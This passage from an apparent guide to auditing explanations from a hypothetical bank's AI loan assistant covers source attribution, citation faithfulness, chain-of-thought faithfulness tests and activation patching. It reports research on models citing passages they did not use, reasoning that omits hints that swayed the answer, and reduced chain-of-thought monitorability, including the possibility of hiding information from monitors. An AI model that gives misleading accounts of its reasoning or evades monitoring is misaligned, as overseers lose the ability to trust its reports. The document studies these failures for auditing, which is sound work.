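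The two Shapley values sum to 42 points, the full effect of having both passages. Shapley values sum to the full effect for any number of sources, as *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) notes in applying them to search programs. The paper also uses a separate measure of interaction to tell whether sources are redundant or useful only in combination. In the loan case, the passages are largely redundant, because their separate effects of 40 and 41 points sum to 81, which is 39 more than their joint effect.

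Leave-one-out tests whether the recommendation would have changed if one passage had been missing from this prompt. Deleting the passage from the bank's policy can have a different effect, because the search would then fetch another in its place. The Shapley value divides the passages' joint effect fairly among them, but it does not predict the result of removing one. Removing the manual would lower declines by 1 point, not the 20.5 points that the Shapley value assigns to it.

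Removing both passages lowered declines by 42 points, but removing either one alone made no detectable difference. This combined result is more informative for an auditor than either set of scores. The difference between the two Shapley values could also easily be due to chance.

A linear model fitted to the four percentages would give the passages the same weights as Shapley, 20.5 and 21.5. But it would predict 92 declines with both passages and 50 with neither, because adding up separate effects cannot represent a case where either passage alone is enough. ContextCite itself would give different weights, because it works with the log-odds of one exact response.

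The usual measures would not reveal the problem, because here they give the same results whether the scores sum to 3 points or 42. Leave-one-out and Shapley both rank the guide first, so removing the top source gives the same drop for both. Both also put the four combinations in the right order, so both have a perfect rank correlation.

The main drawback of exact Shapley values is the computation they require. Two passages have 4 combinations, but ten have 1,024, which would take 102,400 runs at 100 runs per combination. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) identify this computational burden as the primary obstacle to using Shapley values in RAG in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids rerunning the model for each combination. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and the algorithm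 computes exact Shapley values from the ratings. These values divide credit for support, so they cannot show what caused the answer.

### When the model already knows the answer

In the loan case, the assistant still declines 40 times without either passage. Some of those declines may be due to the file, and others to what the model learned about lending during training. If the bank had also trained the model on its policy, the assistant might decline 80 times without the passages, and removing them would have almost no effect.

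Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this situation. They started with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one six passages. Three came from a collection that they then fine-tuned the models on, and three drew on a collection they left out of the fine-tuning. They compared the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, using ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

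Fine-tuning changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores based on the probability of the response also tended to fall, as expected if the model no longer depended on the passages.

Trinh and colleagues then adapted each method to label every passage as knowledge from the context or from the model's weights. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the scores did not separate the two.

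Tests on the original models also showed that the passages were partly redundant. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy as much as all six did. But leaving out those three removed only 44% of the gain, because the other three could partly replace them.

A low leave-one-out score is correct if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, but it doesn't prove that the passage is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure when a passage's score falls because the model has learned the passage's content, but whether it is one depends on what the score is meant to measure.

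Another limitation is that their labels count a passage as knowledge from the weights if it comes from the training collection, even though the model may have read the answer from the copy in its prompt. The result of 0.52 therefore shows that the scores do not identify what the model had been trained on, but it is weaker evidence about whether they identify which copy the model used. The bank should not treat a low score as a sign that the assistant relied on memory.

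### Citations to passages the answer did not depend on

Changing what a passage says is a more direct way to find out whether a model used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it repeated the false number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original. In one case, the edited passages dated a film to 1952, but the model answered 1977 and cited three of those passages.

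They gave six models 800 factual questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. The table covers the answers that gave one number or the other:

| Model | Answers from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
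| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. A citation is therefore very weak evidence of where the answer came from.

The rates depend on how the experimenters edit the passages. When they moved dates by two to five years, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3%. The same model's rate was 18.7% in an earlier version of the test, which had left the original number in some passage titles, where the model could still read it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. A model might use a passage that agrees with its memory but reject one that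 contains an absurd claim.

Wallat and colleagues found post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations, but their results are not directly comparable. According to Abbas and colleagues, Wallat's experiment inserted the model's own statement into an unrelated passage and checked whether the model cited that passage, and the 57% figure came from a condition designed to provoke this behaviour.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory without editing any passages. They measured how often each method ranked a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer based on the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51, and entailment checks did no better than chance.

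The paper argues that the entailment checks failed because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That would be a good explanation in ordinary use, but in this test the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a competent checker should have detected the wrong date. The result seems to show instead that these checkers were bad at comparing numbers, which matters for a bank whose policy contains many thresholds.

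The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and their scores averaged 0.79. They mostly detected whether the model already knew the original number. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. Even for the model with the best result, fewer than half of the flagged answers came from memory.

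### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then used activation patching, copying internal values between the two runs, and measured whether the model would open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

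Whether the model cited a document depended on many components, and in large part on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors.

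Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. So in this model, a citation can appear or disappear without the answer changing.

van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing can run in parallel with answering. The evidence for a complete separation is weaker. They did not trace how the model produces its answers, and they studied one model, mainly with one document at a time. When they applied the same change to 6,808 harder questions with several documents, exactly correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, but correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. Some of the components may therefore help with both tasks.

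### What a citation in the memo proves

Suppose the memo contains the sentence "The seven-month employment gap exceeds the policy limit" and cites a passage in the manual. If the bank has stored the prompt, a reviewer can confirm that the assistant received the passage and that the passage contains a six-month limit. The citation then helps the loan officer check the statement against the policy, whether or not the passage caused the assistant to write it.

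The citation to the manual does not prove that the assistant took the limit from it, because the guide contains the same rule and the model may have learned it in training. Nor does the citation prove that the limit led to the recommendation, since the assistant could have reached "decline" for another reason and cited the rule to justify it. The guide may also have influenced the answer even though the assistant did not cite it.

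The bank can test the rule itself by changing the limit from six months to nine in both the manual and guide passages in the prompt, so that the applicant's gap falls within it. If the bank changes only the manual, the assistant can still read the old limit in the guide. If declines drop from 82 to 45 in 100 runs (invented figures), the limit in the passages affected the recommendation. If the memos still refer to six months, the model is probably relying on its training.

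## Testing whether the model's stated reasons did any work

The easiest explanation for the bank to keep is the one the assistant has already written. The memo gives low income as the reason, and if the model wrote a chain of thought first, the bank also has a longer text that leads to the same conclusion. Some researchers rely on such texts too. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model works.

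A reason can affect the recommendation only if the model writes it first. Editing a reason that follows the word "decline" would be pointless, because it cannot have helped to produce that word. The bank can still check whether such a reason is true by changing the income in the file.

To test this earlier text, the bank needs the full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. It has both if it stored the text and runs an open-weight model. If the assistant doesn't normally write out its reasoning, turning this on for the test means testing a different system. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites findings that merely asking a model for an explanation can worsen its predictions.

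### Editing the reasoning

Two papers from 2023 started this line of work. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and changed the reasoning. The bank could make four such changes:

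- **Cut it short.** Give the model only the first few steps and ask for the answer.
- **Insert an error.** Put a mistake into one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue.
- **Replace a step.** Do the same with a chosen alternative, such as "her income is adequate".
- **Resample from a step.** Keep the text up to a certain step and have the model write the rest many times. Doing this from just before the step, and again from just after it, shows how far the step moved the odds.

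If token probabilities are available, the first test gives a score for each step. *LIFT* (2025) writes it as

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the question and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the reasoning steps. The score measures how much the answer depends on step $i$ and everything after it.

Lanham and colleagues ran their tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned one and 24% of those owned four. When they changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The stated reasoning clearly had some effect on the model's answer to this question.

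The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. These figures come from an old model whose reasoning averaged four sentences, so they may not hold for current reasoning models.

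### What a change or no change implies

If the answer changes in the way the edit implies, the model can use the text, but it may not have needed the text on the original run. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, point out that the model may just be rereading a transcript that now contradicts itself. If the answer changes in some other way, the edit may only have disrupted the model's reasoning. *LIFT* notes that an unnatural or inconsistent step can distort the steps that follow it.

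An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The step may be redundant because the file or another step contains the same information. The model may have reached its answer earlier, possibly before it wrote anything. Or it may correct an error in the step without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 cm instead of the correct 13 cm, then uses 13 in the next step.

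A reasoning step can be true without affecting the answer. Suppose the assistant reads the file, decides to decline because of the low income, and then writes that the income is too low. Editing that sentence might not change the decision, even though the sentence is accurate. Lanham and colleagues likewise say that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion may still be faithful, though there are more ways for it to be unfaithful.

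Resampling can help locate the point where the answer was settled. In an invented example, the assistant declines in 82 of 100 runs when it starts from the file alone. One stored text opens with a sentence about the employment gap, followed by one about income. The assistant declines in 96 of 100 runs that continue after the first sentence, and in 97 of 100 that continue after the second. In that text, the recommendation was nearly certain before income came up.

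### Comparing text edits with changes inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested the same reasoning steps from outside and inside the model. They gave two small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up names, such as "the mentor of Blenk is Grunkum". Each question took two to six lookups, and the model wrote down the result of each one. The researchers worked out in advance what the final answer would be if a given step had a different result. An intervention succeeded only if the model gave exactly that answer, so merely confusing the model was not enough.

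With the 4-billion-parameter model, changing the name in the written step produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. The researchers then left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had the other result. This patching produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. The gap between editing the text and patching was largest on the easiest questions, at 20 points for two lookups and under 7 for six. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of patching fell from 68% at two lookups to 30% at six.

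They conclude that text editing overstates how far a model depends on its reasoning. This is plausible, but the size of the overstatement is uncertain because patching seems to miss some cases of real dependence. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time, even though the answer followed from that fact by construction. Such misses may account for part of the difference between the two methods' results.

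The bank would also find it harder to interpret a successful edit. The only possible recommendations in a memo are "decline" and "approve", so an edit that merely disrupts the assistant's processing can still produce the predicted answer.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts that models use when they reason in writing with those they use when they answer immediately. They ran five models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. To find which features were active just before the answer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each taken to stand for one concept.

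The runs with and without reasoning shared many features. The researchers removed these features from the run without reasoning and measured how far the probability of its answer fell. When the overlap was above the median, the fall was also above its median 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A reviewer who found the same concepts in both runs would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether those concepts affected the answer.

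Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the same number of other features. But the study covered only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, so some of the shared features may represent that answer. Removing those would lower its probability whatever the reasoning contained.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Many studies plant a hint in the question and count the model's reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it. Barez and colleagues report that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

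Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They gave three small open models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time. They then applied other tests to these apparent failures, and found that replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

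The study also used a test that retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Llama 3.2 tended to do better on this test than on the one with dots, while Gemma 3 tended to do worse. Two banks that each relied on a different test could therefore reach different verdicts.

When Zaman and Srivastava collected 16 explanations for each question, at least one of Gemma's mentioned the professor's hint nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its explanations will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time, and the loan officer reads only one memo. Collecting more explanations made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is still useful, because it lets the bank say that a stated reason had an effect without claiming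 that it was the only one. However, an explanation that leaves out the postcode fails the applicant whether the bank calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

Other researchers have checked the tests against a separate standard. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares test results with its own labels of which reasoning is faithful. It reports Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On logic questions, with four models, the results were:

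| Test | Agreement with the labels (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | −0.15 to 0.13 |
| Removing steps | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Inserting errors | 0.06 to 0.30 |

Some labels may also be wrong, but a few errors are unlikely to explain agreement this low. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its metrics on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful. All the metrics differed between the models, but one, based on blocking attention, ranked them in the opposite order from the one expected. The bank should therefore report the edit it made and the change it measured, not a general faithfulness score.

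### Using an explanation to predict the model

A different approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two facts, both with and without the explanation. The score is

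$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

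A model's explanations of its own answers also beat explanations by other models that had given the same answers, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another capable model can also write. Mayne and colleagues add that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters.

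The bank could run a version of this test with its loan officers. An officer who reads in the memo that low income was the reason for a decline would probably predict that deleting the employment gap would not change the recommendation. In the invented prompt-test results, deleting the gap reduced declines from 82 to 31 in 100, so the memo would make her prediction worse for that edit.

### What developers disclose

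A bank that rents a closed model may have to rely partly on the developer's own tests. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for tests of three failures:

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer it has already settled on | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
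| The model needs to write the text, but the words do not describe its computation | Edit or remove the reasoning and see whether performance falls |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls |

None of the three developers reported a full set. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit, which still finds such thinking, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the system card also suggested less faithful reasoning in some scenarios. Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model would probably need such control to disguise its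 reasons on purpose, though having it does not make the reasoning unfaithful.

These disclosures mostly rest on the developers' own evaluations, and each developer defines and measures faithfulness differently. They also describe a model in general, so the bank cannot use them to determine whether low income was the reason for a particular memo.

Monitorability, a separate property from faithfulness, means that someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models analyses of security flaws in computer code, along with the code and reference answers. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A loan officer could likewise miss a mistake in a model's reasoning, even if that reasoning reports exactly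 how the model reached its answer.

### Training a model to predict its own test results

Models are often poor at describing how they work. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had added 36 and 59, said it had used the school method of carrying digits. An analysis of its internals found that it had also used something like a table of memorised sums, which it did not mention.

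Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to train this ability. They added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint, and what the new answer was. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results and, for comparison, trained Llama-3.1-8B to do the same. A second experiment repeated this with activation patching. The table shows how often each prediction was exactly right.

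| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama predicted them, which suggests that a model can learn to use information about itself that other models lack. But this advantage may depend more on the two models being similar than on their being the same model. In a related task, describing what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better.

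This is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants a model to explain itself, because the training rewards explanations that match an experiment rather than ones that sound plausible. The bank would still have to run the experiments. Training took tens of thousands of examples, and a hint in a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a loan file. The researchers say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

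### The low-income reason in the loan case

Suppose the bank has the assistant write out its reasoning before making a recommendation, and the reasoning always includes the sentence "Her income is too low for the amount requested". The bank starts 200 new runs and pauses each one after that sentence. It lets 100 continue unchanged. In the other 100, it replaces the sentence with "Her income is adequate for the amount requested" before letting them continue.

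The unchanged runs end in 82 declines and the edited runs in 78 (invented figures), a difference of 4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 15. As with the postcode, the bank cannot tell from these runs whether the stated reason matters. It would need about 1,560 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points.

Before paying for those, the bank should read what the assistant wrote after the edited sentence. If many texts continue with "However, the file shows an income of only €2,100 a month", the assistant has used the figure in the file instead of the edited one. The bank could also insert a sentence that ought to change the outcome, such as "I will therefore recommend approval". If declines stayed near 82, the assistant's decisions would be largely unaffected by its written reasoning, and editing any single step would reveal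 little.

To find out whether income itself matters, the bank has to raise the income in the file and have the assistant reason again from the start. If declines fell from 82 to 60 (also invented figures), the memo would be right that income counted, even though its sentence about income had no detectable effect. If declines stayed near 82 over enough runs, the bank would have good reason to tell the loan officer to disregard the stated reason on this file.

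## Locating the responsible components by replacing activations

In the hypothetical bank's prompt test, deleting the employment gap cut the declines from 82 to 31 per 100 runs. The gap therefore matters on this file, but the test does not show which parts of the model carry its influence to the word "decline". Since the bank has the model's weights, it can look for those parts with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

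Knowing the location of an attention head can help the bank, though not the applicant. The bank may want to know whether a year of parental leave affects the model in the same way as a spell of unemployment, or where to attempt a repair.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the experiment as a short routine:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one respect.
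2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the first run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the first prompt.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a single activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

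The bank would compare the applicant's file with a version that replaces the sentence about her employment gap with one of the same length saying that she worked throughout. The lengths must match because the software copies activations position by position. Both prompts then continue with the same memo opening, which mentions only her income and ends with "The recommendation is to". If that opening mentioned the gap, the second prompt would still contain it.

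The replaced activation can be as large as the whole vector that a layer passes on at one position, or as small as the output of one head or neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the larger ones to narrow the search. In a Llama model with 28 layers of 24 heads, testing every head at one position takes 672 patched runs for one pair of prompts, and one pair cannot support a general claim. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers all 36 layers of a small Qwen3 model on 160 pairs, and counts an effect only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

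### The logit difference and the recovery score

Researchers often measure the output by a logit difference, here the logit of "decline" minus the logit of "approve". Suppose this difference is +2.0 with the gap in the file and −1.0 without it (all the patching figures for the loan case are invented). By convention, the run that shows the behaviour under study, here the one with the gap, is called the "clean" run. The other is called the "corrupted" run, although its file is not faulty.

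The bank now copies the output of one head in layer 20 from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises from −1.0 to +0.8. The recovery score is the share of the distance between the two runs that the patch covers:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{0.8 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.8}{3.0} = 0.60$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Scores can fall outside this range because some heads work against the answer the model gives. When the two runs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score means little. van Dort and Heuss, for instance, used only pairs on which the model had clear and opposite preferences.

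Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures because each component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components have done, but how much that changes the probability depends on what the probability was before. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both words' logits equally, such as a component that only detects that a verdict comes next.

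A patch can raise the recovery score simply by damaging the model's processing. If the damage left the model with no preference, the logit difference would go from −1.0 to 0, for a recovery score of 0.33, even though the patch had carried no information about the gap. Damage of this kind cannot explain a rise to +0.8. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models apply if-then rules stated in a prompt, guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. The bank should also look at the two logits separately.

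### The prompt pair decides the question

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation finds those that process the language.

The applicant's income is the same in both versions of the bank's file, so a head that responds only to income behaves identically in both runs. It scores about zero even if it pushes strongly towards "decline", because the recovery scores rank components by their contribution to the effect of the employment gap rather than to the recommendation as a whole. To study the effect of the reason for the gap, the bank could keep its length at seven months and change "unemployed" to "on parental leave".

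The two prompts can also differ in whether they include a particular instruction. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters for one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. When the model had avoided the word as instructed, copying late-layer activations from the run without the instruction into the run with it raised the word's probability by up to 38 percentage points. Copying early-layer activations had no effect. When the model had used the word despite the instruction, the same late-layer copy lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points, so the instruction seems to have been making the word more likely. A bank that tells its assistant to ignore postcodes could look for the effect of that instruction in the same way, though ignoring a fact is a different task from avoiding a word.

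The position where activations are replaced matters as much as the wording. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies how two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. The evidence suggests that the models choose an option soon after processing the last one, and attach it to a letter such as "B" only just before answering. Patching only at the last position can therefore find the components that produce the letter but miss those that choose the option. Similarly, the head in layer 20 of the bank's model may only be passing on a decision that the model made while processing the file.

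### Ablation and causal tracing

Ablation does not need a matched pair of prompts. It replaces an activation with a standard value or with one from some other prompt:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero, which has no special meaning inside the network.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over many prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the value from a run on a different prompt. The results vary a lot with the choice of prompt, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew on 15 alternative prompts.

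Zero and mean ablation remove everything a component does on this input. If a head handles both employment history and English grammar, ablating it may change the memo for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer a matched pair in most situations. They add that patching tends to keep the network closer to the states it normally runs in.

In early work on facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors that represent the words of a prompt, so that the model lost the fact it was about to state. They then restored the original activations at one place after another to see where this brought the fact back, a method they called causal tracing. Researchers now use the noise version less, partly because its results are sensitive to the amount of noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, slightly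 less noise than the original amount can leave the model able to give the right answer.

Meng and colleagues then edited the model's weights where they had located the facts. But Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the location given by causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. If the bank wants the assistant to stop penalising employment gaps, it cannot assume that the head with the highest recovery score is the right one to change. It has to make the change and run the files again to see whether it worked.

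### Copying in both directions

The bank can also copy the same head's output in the other direction, from the run without the gap into the run with it. If the logit difference then falls only from +2.0 to +1.7, the loss is 0.3 out of 3.0, or 0.10.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree, depending on how components combine. If a later component responds only when A and B are both active, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, but removing either one breaks it. In an "or" case, where A or B is enough on its own, like the bank's two policy passages, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but removing just one leaves it intact. The bank's result, 0.60 in one direction and 0.10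 in the other, looks like an "or" case.

*PatchLens* treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the information was elsewhere. This inference would be wrong in the "and" case.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the measure. If "decline" and "approve" are the only likely words, the same two experiments give:

| Measure | Recovery from copying the head in | Loss from copying it out |
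|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "decline" | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Whether "decline" ranks first | 1 | 0 |

Someone who used only the last measure would report that this head restores the whole behaviour and that removing it makes no difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing the measure or the corruption method could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. The bank should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results, and report the raw logit differences alongside the scores.

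### Backup components

The best-known example of the "or" pattern comes from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" over "John", and three heads in its late layers play a large part in producing the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit difference between the names is 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which contribute little while the first three are working, make up for most of the loss.

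When a layer is ablated, a later layer sometimes compensates by increasing its own contribution, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logits with the effect of ablating that layer. Ablation should do at least as much damage as removing the direct contribution alone, since it can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it did less, because a later layer compensated. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

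Backup heads account for only part of the compensation. Some also comes from negative heads, which normally lower the score of the word the model is about to write. When the heads that favour "Mary" are disabled, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, so its score partly recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the names task to two such heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds self-repair across model sizes and families, but the repair is imperfect, so ablating an important head usually still has some effect.

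In the loan case, copying the head in added 1.8 to the logit difference. If nothing else had reacted, copying it out should have removed about the same amount, leaving +0.2. The result was +1.7, so the rest of the network seems to have replaced 1.5 of the 1.8, or 83%. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation measured by McGrath and colleagues at about 70%, so 83% would be high but plausible. However, the calculation assumes that effects add up, which they may not. If later layers respond less as evidence accumulates, they could produce the same two numbers without any other component compensating.

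Gong and colleagues' method can help decide between these explanations. It ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already removed, to find heads whose effect is larger the second time. In the names task, this ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time, because a completely dormant backup does nothing that such a method could detect. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their method no longer found the backups.

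Suppose the bank does this and finds a second head in layer 23. Removing it from the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.1. Removing it when the first head is already gone lowers the difference by 1.4, from +1.7 to +0.3. Together the two heads account for 1.7 out of 3.0, a fraction of 0.57, although the fractions for removing each one alone are 0.10 and 0.03.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are therefore risky words in a report on the assistant. The first head is close to unnecessary on its own, but the pair is necessary for more than half of the effect. The first head is also not strictly sufficient, since it restores only 60% of the difference, and only when the rest of the model runs normally on this file. The bank would do better to state what it copied, in which direction, and how much the output changed. It should also not expect to fix the assistant by switching off the first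 head, because the second would compensate for most of the loss.

### Following a path between components

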